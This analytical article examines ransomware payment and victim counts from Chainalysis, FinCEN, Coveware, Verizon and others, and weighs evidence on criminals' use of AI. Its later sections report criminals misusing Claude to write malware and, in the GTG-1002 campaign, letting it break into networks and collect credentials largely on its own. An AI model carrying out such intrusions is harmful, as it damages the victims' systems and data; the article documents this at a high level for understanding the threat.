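# What ransomware payment and incident data show about AI's effect on cybercrime

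## How are ransomware attacks and payments counted?

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can demand money to restore it. Officials and security firms warn that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring more and worse attacks. But the best-known estimate of what the criminals earn, from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, fell by about a third in 2024 and stayed roughly flat in 2025, while claimed attacks rose by half.

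In most datasets, "ransomware" also covers data-theft extortion, in which criminals threaten to publish stolen data unless they are paid, without encrypting anything. Nobody has a full list of attacks or payments, and each organisation that publishes figures sees only part of the crime.

### One extortion, step by step

Suppose the victim is an American manufacturer with 400 employees. The attack may begin with a purchase from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access to others. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (the DBIR; Hylender, Langlois, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) examined brokers' offers and found that access typically cost around $700 through an ordinary account and around $1,300 through an administrator's account. If the buyer pays in cryptocurrency, the transfer appears on a public blockchain, and Chainalysis can count it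 once it knows that the receiving address belongs to a broker. Chainalysis counted about $14 million of these payments in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. At this point the manufacturer does not know about the break-in and is not included in any count of victims.

The buyer may work with a ransomware-as-a-service group, in which developers supply ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, for a share of the ransom. As an affiliate, the buyer explores the network, copies files and encrypts the originals. If the manufacturer calls Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists for their victims, Coveware adds the case to its quarterly figures. If it calls a forensics firm, an insurance broker or the police, that organisation may pass an anonymised record to Verizon, a telecommunications company that combines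 incident records from almost a hundred such contributors.

If talks stall, the group posts the manufacturer's name on its leak site, a website where criminals name their victims and publish stolen data. Several security firms then add the manufacturer to their counts of claimed victims, as they would even if the group had made up the attack.

The manufacturer then pays or refuses. If it pays, it uses cryptocurrency, nearly always Bitcoin, and a bank or exchange that handles the money may report the transaction to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Chainalysis counts the transfer in its total of on-chain payments if it can attribute the receiving address to a criminal. If the manufacturer refuses, Chainalysis has nothing to count. The only records of the refusal are then the files of whoever helped, the leak site, and possibly an IT manager's answer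 to a survey some months later.

### Counting the money

Chainalysis adds up the payments received by addresses it has attributed to ransomware groups. Its total is a lower bound because it leaves out payments to addresses not yet linked to these groups, and it rises as Chainalysis identifies more of them. Chainalysis first estimated 2024 payments at $813 million. A year later, it raised that estimate to $892 million, an increase of almost 10%.

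Chainalysis reported that ransomware payments fell by 8% in 2025, to about $820 million, but it was comparing its first estimate for 2025 with a 2024 estimate that had since been revised upward. The first estimate for 2025 is about 1% higher than the first estimate for 2024. The Record reported that Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million, which would eliminate the decline.

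FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* is based on financial institutions' reports of suspicious activity. Analysts searched the reports for variations of the word "ransomware", checked them for duplicates and false positives, and dated each incident by when the attack happened. They found 7,395 reports on 4,194 incidents, with more than $2.1 billion in payments over the three years. The payment total can be too low because institutions don't report ransom payments they fail to recognise. It can also be too high because reports may include attempted payments, transfers between accounts or running totals that repeat earlier activity. The analysts also excluded reports filed after 1 February 2025, so the figures for late 2024 are probably too low.

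FinCEN's total for 2024 is $734 million, which is surprisingly close to Chainalysis's worldwide $892 million, given that American organisations made up only 42% of the claimed victims that the security firm GuidePoint counted in the third quarter of 2026. Perhaps American victims pay more, attempted payments inflate FinCEN's total, or Chainalysis misses a good deal of money paid elsewhere. The published figures don't show which of these explanations is right. Both sources find that Bitcoin dominates, which makes Chainalysis's tracing easier because Bitcoin's blockchain is public. FinCEN found 3,489 reported payments in Bitcoin and 55 in Monero, a currency that is much harder to trace.

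Neither source is enough to calculate a payment rate, the share of victims who pay, without a count of victims from elsewhere. Only 176 of FinCEN's 7,395 reports concern a victim who did not pay. Australia's newer system has the same gap because it requires a report only when a victim pays. Since May 2025, businesses above a modest turnover have had to report ransom payments within 72 hours.

### Counting the victims

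The most quoted counts of ransomware attacks come indirectly from the attackers, because trackers collect the names that groups post on leak sites. For the third quarter of 2026, Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks (Coker, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, 2026), GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims (Hinton, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, 2026), and Check Point counted 2,830 (Pogorelec, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, 2026). The highest count is only about 8% above the lowest, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the trackers all rely on claims by the same criminals.

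Victims have not confirmed these posts, and groups often remove the names of those who pay, as Hinton notes. Arete, an incident response firm, told Chainalysis that in 2025 several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other groups' sites, which "skewed data leak site posting rates" (Chainalysis, *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, February 2026). A leak-site count can be too high because it includes recycled and invented victims, or too low because some victims pay before a group posts their names.

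To test how reliable ransomware groups' posts about their victims are, Hylender and colleagues compared the number of victims each group had publicised with the payments that reached its known cryptocurrency wallets. In the median group, about 9% of publicised victims had paid. Other estimates of the payment rate are much higher, so they suspect that a significant share of the posts are fabricated.

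The suspicion is reasonable, but the 9% is rough because individual victims could not be matched to individual payments. The ratio is too high when victims pay quickly and never appear on the site, and too low when payments go to wallets that nobody has identified. A median across groups also gives an obscure gang that invents most of its victims the same weight as a large one that collects most of the money.

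The DBIR's main dataset pools records from incident response companies, police forces, insurers and others, in the hope that their biases will partly cancel out. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from November 2024 to October 2025. But the pool changes from year to year. Ransomware's share of breaches rose from 44% to 48% in this edition, for which the team also expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware actors' activity. The extra ransomware cases could raise the share by themselves, though Hylender and colleagues do not draw that connection. They also expanded their collection on espionage campaigns, which would lower ransomware's share, so the size of any distortion is unknown. There is more reason to trust their figures on ransom amounts, because the downward trend remained after new contributors made that sample three or four times larger and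 the team recalculated earlier years.

Coveware's figures come only from cases it handled. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (Coveware by Veeam, 2026) describes them as "observed casework, not a representative market sample". Victims who restore from backups and ignore the ransom note have little need for a negotiator, and their absence from the data should push Coveware's payment rate up. But Coveware also advises clients to start from a position of not paying, which should push the rate down.

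Coveware's averages also vary sharply from quarter to quarter. The average payment rose 176% to $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, largely because one group extracted large sums from law firms. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the average fell 45% in the next quarter, while the median rose 167%.

Payment rates from two firms can move in opposite directions in the same year. At S-RM, another incident response company, the share of ransomware victims who paid rose from 14% to 24% in 2025, according to IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply*, while Coveware's rate fell slightly. GuidePoint's rate for the third quarter of 2026, just under 21%, is based on 29 negotiations, so about six clients paid.

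The security company Sophos surveys victims instead. For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous 12 months. This method can find victims who never hired a negotiator and never appeared on a leak site. The survey excludes organisations with fewer than 100 or more than 5,000 employees, and it depends on what respondents remember and are willing to admit. It also counts attacks that defenders stopped before any encryption, which made up 41% of those reported.

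### Why the payment rates disagree

These differences matter most when someone quotes "the" share of victims who pay. Four recent figures run from 23% to 48%.

| Payment rate | Source | Period | Who counts as a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | Sophos | 12 months before a survey in January–March 2026 | Surveyed organisations whose data attackers encrypted (1,214) |
| 31% | DBIR | November 2024–October 2025 | Ransomware cases from pooled sources (400) |
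| 28% | Chainalysis, via The Record | 2025 | Not defined |
| 23% | Coveware | July–September 2025 | Coveware's own cases, with encryption, data theft or other extortion |

Sophos's figure differs from the others mainly because of its denominator. Its 48% covers only respondents whose data attackers encrypted, which makes about 583 payers. If nobody else paid, those payers make up about 27% of all 2,158 organisations surveyed. Sophos does not publish this rate, which is calculated here from its numbers. Attackers held another 2% of the organisations to ransom without encrypting anything, and if all of them had paid too, the rate would still be only about 29%.

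The different denominators cannot fully explain the gap, though. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), the source of the 23%, reports confirmed encryption in nearly nine out of ten incidents. This means that at most about 26% of Coveware's clients with encrypted data paid, compared with 48% in Sophos's survey. Coveware negotiates for its clients and is openly sceptical of paying, while many of Sophos's respondents presumably had no such negotiator. Coveware's payment rate was lower still, at 19%, for incidents involving only data theft.

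The DBIR's 31% payment rate is calculated from the 69% of victims who did not pay. It is based on 400 cases, a small fraction of the ransomware breaches in the same edition. Those cases include both encryption and data theft without encryption.

Chainalysis's 28% is the hardest rate to interpret because the text of its report doesn't define the numerator or denominator. The figure directly follows the 50% rise in claimed victims, which suggests that Chainalysis divided on-chain payments by leak-site posts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* gives the rates as 63% for 2024 and 29% for 2025. If claimed victims are the denominator, those rates imply that about 31% fewer victims paid in 2025. That is possible, since the median payment grew several times over, but it doesn't prove that claimed victims are the denominator. Invented victims and payments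 to unidentified wallets would lower a rate calculated this way, while payers never named on a leak site would raise it.

Typical payments vary between sources even more than payment rates do. The median is about $60,000 in Chainalysis's data for 2025, close to $140,000 in both the DBIR and Coveware's data for the third quarter of 2025, and $769,000 among Sophos's respondents. Victim size probably explains part of the difference, since Sophos surveys only organisations with at least 100 employees and Chainalysis has no such minimum. Following one source over time is safer than comparing amounts between sources, provided its collection methods have not changed.

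These counts of payments and victims don't show whether the criminals used AI. A Bitcoin transfer looks the same whether a person or a language model wrote the ransom note, and a leak-site post doesn't describe how the group got in. The 2026 DBIR has figures on criminals' use of AI, but they cover 793 users whom the AI company Anthropic caught misusing its models, and Hylender and colleagues could not link those users to particular breaches in their incident data.

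## Did ransom payments fall while attacks rose?

Ransom payments fell sharply in 2024 and changed little in 2025, while the number of claimed victims rose in both years. Two independent sources, one based on blockchain transfers and the other on bank reports, show the 2024 fall. The evidence that attacks rose is weaker because it comes mostly from the criminals' own claims. No annual payment total is available for 2026 yet. Coveware's negotiation figures suggest that criminals earned more per case in 2026, but that result depends on a few very large payments.

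### Why payments fell in 2024

In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Chainalysis estimated that ransomware groups received about $814 million in 2024, 35% less than the record $1.25 billion in 2023. A later estimate of $892 million for 2024 reduces the fall to about 29%.

All of the decline came in the second half of the year. By mid-2024 Chainalysis had counted $460 million in payments, about 2% more than in the first half of 2023, and it expected another record. Payments then fell 34.9% from the first half to the second. That percentage fits the annual total only if Chainalysis later raised its first-half estimate to about $493 million, which leaves about $321 million for the second half. A single $75 million payment to the Dark Angels group accounts for more than two-fifths of the difference between the two halves.

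Chainalysis attributed the annual fall mainly to police action, better international cooperation and a growing refusal to pay. The police action hit the two largest ransomware-as-a-service groups. US authorities disrupted ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, in December 2023, and its operators then shut the business down and kept money they owed to their affiliates. In February 2024 British and American police disrupted LockBit, and payments to it fell by about 79% in the second half of the year.

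No other group quickly took their place. Lizzie Cookson of Coveware told Chainalysis that the market was full of newcomers who attacked small and medium-sized organisations and demanded less. RansomHub, a new group, took in many of the displaced affiliates and named more victims than any other group in 2024, but it ranked only in the top ten by revenue.

Victims refused to pay partly because of the same events. When police seized LockBit's systems, they found stolen data that the group had promised to delete. Jackie Burns Koven of Chainalysis said this discovery and the ALPHV exit scam had destroyed the main reason for paying, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments drop for first time in years following law enforcement disruptions*. She also thought victims were better prepared. But she called the improvement "extremely fragile" because new groups and new software flaws would keep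 appearing.

FinCEN's figures, which come from American financial institutions, show a fall of similar size. Reported payments dropped by a third, from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, while incidents fell only slightly, from 1,512 to 1,476. Nearly all of these incidents involved a payment, so the number of victims who paid probably stayed about the same. If attacks rose, a larger share of victims may still have refused to pay.

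The change in FinCEN's data was in the amount per incident. The average fell by about 32%, from roughly $728,000 to $497,000, but the median by only 11%, from $175,000 to $155,257. When an average falls much more than a median, the largest payments have usually become rarer or smaller.

The loss of ALPHV and LockBit would have this effect. From 2022 to 2024, ALPHV's incidents averaged about $1.1 million and LockBit's about $715,000, and the two groups together accounted for more than a quarter of the money reported. Akira averaged about $320,000. It was the only one of the ten highest-earning groups in the first half of 2024 to grow in the second half. FinCEN also links the fall to the two police operations. Its data therefore support police action as a cause more directly than they support refusal to pay, which they are poorly suited to measure.

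FinCEN's payment total rose by 77% in 2023, and the fall in 2024 reversed about three-quarters of that increase. The 2024 total was still the third-highest since the reports began in 2013.

### More claims and similar income in 2025

Chainalysis reported that ransom payments fell 8% to $820 million in 2025, but this fall is likely to disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments, so it is safer to describe the year as flat. In *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem*, TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company, estimated payments of about $850 million, essentially the same as in 2024.

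Claimed victims rose by 50% in the leak-site data that Chainalysis used and by 44% in TRM's. To see what this means for criminals' income, it helps to split revenue into three parts:

Revenue = number of victims × payment rate × average payment

A 50% rise in claimed victims and an 8% fall in revenue mean that criminals earned about 39% less per claimed victim in 2025 than in 2024 (0.92 ÷ 1.5 = 0.61). If total revenue for 2025 reaches $900 million, the fall is 33%. TRM's figures give a fall of about 31%.

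These calculations treat every name on a leak site as a real victim. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future told Chainalysis that, after the police operation, up to 68% of the victims listed on LockBit's site were repeated or invented. If false claims became more common in 2025, revenue per victim fell less than calculated. But false claims more likely explain part of the fall than all of it, because to explain all of it, the share of posts that were genuine would have had to drop by 33% to 39% in a single year.

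Revenue per victim could have fallen because a smaller share of victims paid or because the average payment shrank. If the Chainalysis payment rates reported in Infosecurity Magazine are shares of claimed victims, about 31% fewer victims paid in 2025, and the average payment must have risen by about a third to produce the reported revenue. In that case, the whole fall in revenue per victim came from a larger share of victims refusing to pay.

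The median payment in Chainalysis's data rose much more, from $12,738 to $59,556. In The Defiant's article *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*, Koven said the increase was probably due to unusually high payments and did not signal a return to attacks on very large companies. This explanation is incomplete because a few very large payments hardly change a median.

A change in the mix of small and medium payments is a more plausible explanation. In 2024, Chainalysis found three clusters of payments: one below about $1,000, one around $10,000 and one above $100,000. When payments are clustered like this, the median can jump towards the next cluster if the criminals who collect the smallest sums become less active, even if the remaining criminals don't raise their prices.

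TRM Labs found what looks like the opposite trend. The number of ransomware strains receiving payments between $1,000 and $10,000 rose from 6 to 15, and the number receiving between $10,000 and $100,000 rose from 24 to 38. Activity between $250,000 and $500,000 declined. Both findings can be true because TRM counted strains, many of them new and earning very little, while Chainalysis calculated the median payment.

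Both companies say the market has split into many small groups. TRM identified 93 new strains in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024, though established groups still collected most of the money. Corsin Camichel, founder of the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that criminals were attacking more small and medium-sized businesses because they believed these businesses pay faster. Since payments had not risen with the number of claimed attacks, he concluded that attackers were "working harder for diminishing returns". Chainalysis said payments were also held down by better incident response, closer regulatory scrutiny and police action against the hosting and money-laundering services that criminals use.

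However, victims reported significantly higher ransomware losses to the FBI in 2025 than in 2024, according to SC Media's *Cyber-enabled fraud, ransomware losses spike, FBI reports*. Reported losses can rise because more victims file complaints, so these figures are weaker evidence about criminals' income than traced payments.

Damage can also rise while ransom income stays flat. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and cost an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), roughly three times the total ransom payments that Chainalysis traced in 2025.

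### The long decline in the payment rate

The share of ransomware victims who paid began falling long before the police operations of 2024. Coveware by Veeam found that 85% of the victims it worked with paid at the start of 2019. The average rate was 77% for 2019 as a whole, 49% in 2021, 37% in 2023 and 24% in 2025. About three-quarters of the fall from the 2019 average had happened by 2023. The disruption of LockBit and ALPHV therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have kept it going.

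Coveware's main explanation is that victims got better at recovering without paying. Backups are now standard practice, and two-thirds of decisions to pay result from failed or missing backups. Criminals responded by stealing data as well as encrypting it, because a backup doesn't stop them from publishing it. That worked for a time, but victims gradually learned they couldn't check whether a group had deleted their files.

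The group CL0P specialises in exploiting a flaw in widely used software to steal data from many organisations at once, which can increase the number of victims without a matching increase in income. Its 2023 attack through GoAnywhere, a file-transfer product, affected more than 100 organisations, and close to 20% of them paid. Months later, its attack through MOVEit, a similar product, affected more than 2,000, but only about 2.5% paid. The second attack therefore had roughly 20 times as many victims but only two or three times as many payers. In 2024, CL0P's attack through a third product, made by Cleo, affected several hundred organisations, and none paid. A few campaigns like these can raise the number of victims listed on leak sites and lower the payment rate in the same year.

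The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* also shows that ransomware's share of breaches rose from 44% to 48%, while 69% of victims did not pay. The median payment fell 7%, from $150,000 to $139,875.

Criminals can earn more per case even when a smaller share of victims pays. At the start of 2019, 85% of victims in Coveware's cases paid, and the average payment was $12,762, so criminals earned about $10,800 per case. In the third quarter of 2025, 23% paid, but the average payment was $376,941, so criminals earned about $87,000 per case, about eight times as much as in early 2019.

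### Did income per case rise in 2026?

The same multiplication gives a rough measure of how criminals' income changed in 2026. The last column of the table shows the results, calculated from Coveware's published rates and averages. Coveware did not restate its payments for the second quarter of 2025, so that quarter's figures are worked out from the percentage changes it gave in the following quarter.

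| Quarter | Payment rate | Average payment | Median payment | Average income per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 26% | about $1.1 million | about $400,000 | about $290,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 23% | $376,941 | $140,000 | $87,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 20% | $591,988 | $325,000 | $118,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | $680,081 | $300,750 | $156,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $1,880,612 | $150,000 | $357,000 |
| Q3 2026 | just over 20% | $1,025,278 | $400,000 | about $210,000 |

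Coveware wrote that "nearly 80%" of incidents in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. This figure almost certainly covers all cases, although it appears in a paragraph about data theft and could be read as covering only those without encryption. Coveware said both payment rates had risen slightly since the previous quarter, when 19% of all clients and 15% of data-theft victims had paid. A rate of just over 20% would be a slight increase from 19% but not from 15%.

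Income per case in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twice as high as a year earlier, but more than a quarter lower than in the second quarter of 2025. The third quarter of 2025 was unusually low. The average payment had just fallen by 66%, and 34% of cases involved Akira, a group that attacks many medium-sized companies and demands relatively small ransoms.

Averaging several quarters reduces this problem. The average for the first three quarters of 2026 is about $241,000 per case, compared with about $164,000 for the last three quarters of 2025. This suggests that payments rose by almost half, but much of the increase comes from the second quarter of 2026, when the average payment almost tripled and the median halved.

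Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* attributes that split to a handful of very large payments, mainly to the Silent Ransom Group, also known as Luna Moth. The group targets prominent law firms. Its members phone employees while posing as IT support, and some have walked into offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer. They copy confidential client files and threaten to publish them, but don't encrypt anything.

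The average is based on a small number of payments. Coveware does not state how many cases it handled, but its percentages for industries and company sizes all match whole numbers of cases out of 99. If there were 99 cases and 19% of the victims paid, there were about 19 payments, worth about $36 million in total. If 16 of those victims paid the previous quarter's average of $680,081, three payments of about $8.3 million each would account for the rest.

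If those three victims had refused, income per case for the quarter would have been about $110,000 instead of $357,000. The mean for the first three quarters of 2026 would have been about $159,000, slightly below the 2025 figure. The decisions of three law firms could therefore determine whether income per case appears to have risen or stayed flat. The individual payments are hypothetical, and the 2025 figures probably include some large payments too, but the sample is too small to show whether income per case rose.

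Changes in Coveware's clients add to the uncertainty. Companies with more than 10,000 employees made up 19% of cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 14% in the first, and larger companies can pay more. The third quarter is somewhat better evidence of a recovery in payments, because the median rose to $400,000 even as the average fell, which a few huge payments could not have caused. Still, $400,000 is only about what the median was in the second quarter of 2025.

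The trackers also disagree on how quickly attacks increased. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 6,256 victims for the first half of 2026, up 45% on a year earlier, but gives a total of 5,410 elsewhere on the same page. The security company Bitdefender counted 4,641 claimed attacks, up only 6% from 4,381, according to Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). Flashpoint's 45% rise implies about 4,300 victims in the first half of 2025, close to Bitdefender's count, so the two firms disagree mainly about 2026. Coker's *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull* (2026) reports that claimed attacks rose 19% from June to July, after a quieter second quarter.

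Flashpoint pairs its 2026 count with ransomware revenue of $820 million, but that figure is Chainalysis's total for 2025. Chainalysis published each of its last two annual estimates in February, so its first comparable estimate for 2026 will probably come out in early 2027.

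## How much do ransomware criminals use AI?

Many criminals use AI, mostly to prepare attacks, but nobody has a reliable figure for the share of ransomware attacks that involve it. The highest published estimates, above 80%, come from victims' impressions or from counting every attack by groups thought to use AI. Better evidence comes from one AI company's records of misuse and from investigations of individual attacks.

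The answer also depends on what counts as use. In an AI-assisted attack, people use AI for some tasks, such as writing code or messages. Even using a chatbot to correct the grammar of a ransom note counts. In an AI-run attack, an AI agent (a language model that can choose and carry out actions on a computer) completes several stages with little human direction. Most headline figures don't separate the two kinds of attack.

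### What victims say

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) made the 84% figure widely known in October 2026. The figure comes from a survey by Semperis, which sells protection for the systems that control employees' logins. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

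Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) gives the 84% as a share of attacks, while the CBS News story gives it as a share of victims. These shares can differ because 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. For example, if every victim had suffered two unrelated attacks and 60% of attacks involved AI, 84% of victims would have suffered at least one attack involving AI (1 − 0.4² = 0.84).

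Semperis's headline figure of 84% may also combine two different kinds of attack. Of the respondents, 40% said they were victims of an "AI-based" attack, and 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These figures add up to exactly 84%. If Semperis combined them, fewer than half of the victims said criminals had used AI as a tool. The rest reported attacks on their own AI, which a person can carry out without using AI.

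Victims also have little way of knowing whether criminals used AI. Their evidence is the emails, the malicious software and the records of what the intruder did. A well-written email could come from a language model or from a criminal who writes well. Investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent from its behaviour on a network, but that takes detailed forensic work, which an IT manager answering a survey may not have done.

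The respondents may not be typical victims either, since 59% of their organisations had paid a ransom. That is higher than any of the recent payment rates from Sophos, the DBIR, Chainalysis and Coveware.

Other security companies have asked whether AI makes attacks more effective. In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of victims said it had done so in their case. In a survey commissioned by Halcyon, 78% of leaders said AI had made ransomware attacks more effective. To know this, a victim would have to compare the attack with a similar one carried out without AI, so the answers are better evidence of what security staff believe than of AI's effect. All three companies also sell products that protect against the attacks they asked about.

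### The withdrawn 80% estimate

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier estimate that did not depend on victims' answers. It examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 81%, to groups that used AI. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

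The paper counted every attack by a group it classified as an AI user, whether or not anyone used AI in that attack, so its count doesn't support the summary's claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". The 2,272 attacks came from only eight groups. LockBit accounts for 815, so reclassifying that one group would cut the share from 81% to 52%.

The sources Siegel and colleagues cite in their list of groups only weakly support the classification. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and Black Basta, they cite general US government advisories about each group. For Akira, they cite a web page whose title predicts AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period they studied. Only the source for FunkSec has a title that describes the group as already powered by AI. FunkSec carried out 74 of the attacks, or 2.6%.

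Security researchers criticized the paper later in 2025. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said it contained no evidence that they used AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He also objected that it described Emotet, malware that had disappeared years earlier, as AI-driven. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-driven, though both spread in 2017, years before criminals could use chatbots to write code.

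MIT Sloan then removed the paper from its website and promised a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Michael Siegel told critics that the main points were that criminals were using AI more and that researchers should find a way to measure it. That is a much weaker claim than the one in the paper's subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*.

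Beaumont's own conclusion may go too far in the other direction. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". His reason is that incident responders still find that attackers get in through stolen passwords and unpatched devices. But criminals can use AI to help them break into an unpatched device, so finding that they got in that way doesn't rule out that they used AI.

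### A DBIR finding that was not about AI

In the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, Verizon found that 31% of breaches began when attackers exploited a software vulnerability, a flaw that lets them into a system. Some headlines presented this as a finding about AI, but the figure comes from incident records and doesn't measure whether the attackers used AI. Verizon's summary presents its AI findings separately, and they come from accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for misuse.

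When the holders of those accounts asked Claude for help getting into a network, 32% of the techniques involved exploiting vulnerabilities. This is easy to confuse with the 31% figure, which describes breaches rather than requests to an AI model.

### What Anthropic found in banned accounts

The Anthropic data are much better evidence of AI use than the surveys because they record what people asked an AI model to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected accounts with enough detail to analyse and classified 13,873 actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Verizon analysed 793 accounts from the first 11 months of the same period.

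Most of the activity was preparation. About 67% of the 832 account holders used Claude to develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise malicious code or files. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move between systems inside a victim's network. An attacker at this stage has to respond to whatever the network contains, so using AI here is closer to an AI-run attack than using it to write code in advance.

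The mix of uses changed slightly over the year. In the second six months, Guru and colleagues saw 12% less use of AI for developing attack tools and about 9% less for phishing, which means tricking people with deceptive messages. They saw about 9% more use for finding user accounts on a victim's systems and 6% more for copying data out automatically. These increases suggest that more people were using Claude after breaking in.

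Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depended on the user's intent and skill, up to 35 on how much the model could help, and up to 30 on actual or possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

That increase was mainly a move from low to medium risk. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* says fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts, or seven at most, were high or critical risk. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic got better at finding serious misuse, the banned accounts would look riskier even if criminals had not changed their behaviour.

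The Verizon team used the accounts to test whether AI was helping criminals do things that few could do before. For each technique, the team counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that used it. The median was 55, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Criminals were therefore using AI mostly for work that other criminals had already automated.

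This test could miss real changes, though. It counts only methods already in the ATT&CK catalogue, so it can't detect entirely new ones. Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue also had no entry for an AI agent that links several stages of an attack. An AI-run attack that used only ordinary techniques would therefore look like any other attack in these figures. The test would also miss an increase in capable attackers if AI let less skilled people use common techniques.

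The study cannot show what share of ransomware criminals use AI. It covers only accounts that Anthropic caught misusing its models, so it leaves out criminals who use other models or run downloadable ones on their own computers. It includes many kinds of malicious activity besides ransomware, and it does not connect any account to a ransom payment. Anthropic designed the risk score itself and had Claude grade each user's technical skill, although leaving out that grade barely changed the ranking of the accounts.

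### Documented cases

Investigations of individual attacks provide the strongest evidence that criminals use AI for extortion, but they can't show how common this is. In August 2025, Anthropic reported an AI-assisted extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. For comparison, each of the main leak-site trackers counted more than 2,600 claimed attacks or victims in the third quarter of 2026.

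The best-documented attack run almost entirely by AI was for espionage. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had disrupted a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which Verizon's researchers describe as state-sponsored. The group connected Claude to widely available security-testing tools and let it act on victims' networks. Claude explored systems, broke into them, collected passwords and keys, and selected its next steps without waiting for instructions. People set the goals and directed the final download of stolen data.

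Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, though it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts they rated as low risk. It stood out for how much of the work Claude did on its own. A ransomware group would need to do much of the same work before it could steal or encrypt a victim's files, so the case shows that AI-run extortion is plausible.

A ransomware attack on European schools has since come closer to it. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) concludes that a person carried out some parts of the attack and an AI agent carried out others. It was the first such case that the security company Bitdefender had investigated. This suggests that such attacks were still rare among its cases, although investigators could have missed an AI agent in earlier ones.

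Security firms disagree on how much this development matters. *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* (Geller, 2026) describes an October 2026 report in which Microsoft warns of AI automating ransomware attacks. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that S-RM, which handled more than 800 incidents in 2025, did not consider fully autonomous attacks the more pressing risk. S-RM noted that AI was improving how attackers communicate. The two views are partly compatible because S-RM was describing 2025 and the attack on the schools came to light in late 2026.

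### Does AI leave a trace in how attackers get in?

If AI were changing ransomware on a large scale, the change might appear in how attackers get into networks. AI that finds and exploits vulnerabilities could make that kind of break-in more common, and AI that writes convincing messages could make phishing more common. But the main sources disagree about which ways of getting in are growing.

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* shows exploited vulnerabilities rising from 20% to 31% of breaches and becoming the most common way in. But Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) shows them falling by 14 percentage points to 18% of ransomware attacks. For the first time in four years, they were not the most common way in, and malicious email (26%) and phishing (24%) now rank first and second. Coveware also saw exploitation decline in the second quarter of 2026.

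Verizon and Sophos both cover most of 2025, so the period covered does not explain the difference between them. Verizon also includes breaches without ransomware, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. In Verizon's category of complex intrusions, 77% of cases involved ransomware and 39% involved an exploited vulnerability, more than twice Sophos's 18%, though the 39% counts exploitation at any stage of an attack, not only the first.

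A more likely explanation is that the two sources collect cases differently. Sophos surveys victims, while Verizon pools incident records and now collects more bulk data on large extortion campaigns. If many of those records come from mass campaigns like CL0P's, they would raise the share of breaches that begin with an exploited vulnerability.

Even if Verizon's increase is real, slower patching could explain much of it. The US government keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In 2025, the median organisation had 16 of these to fix, up from 11 a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38%.

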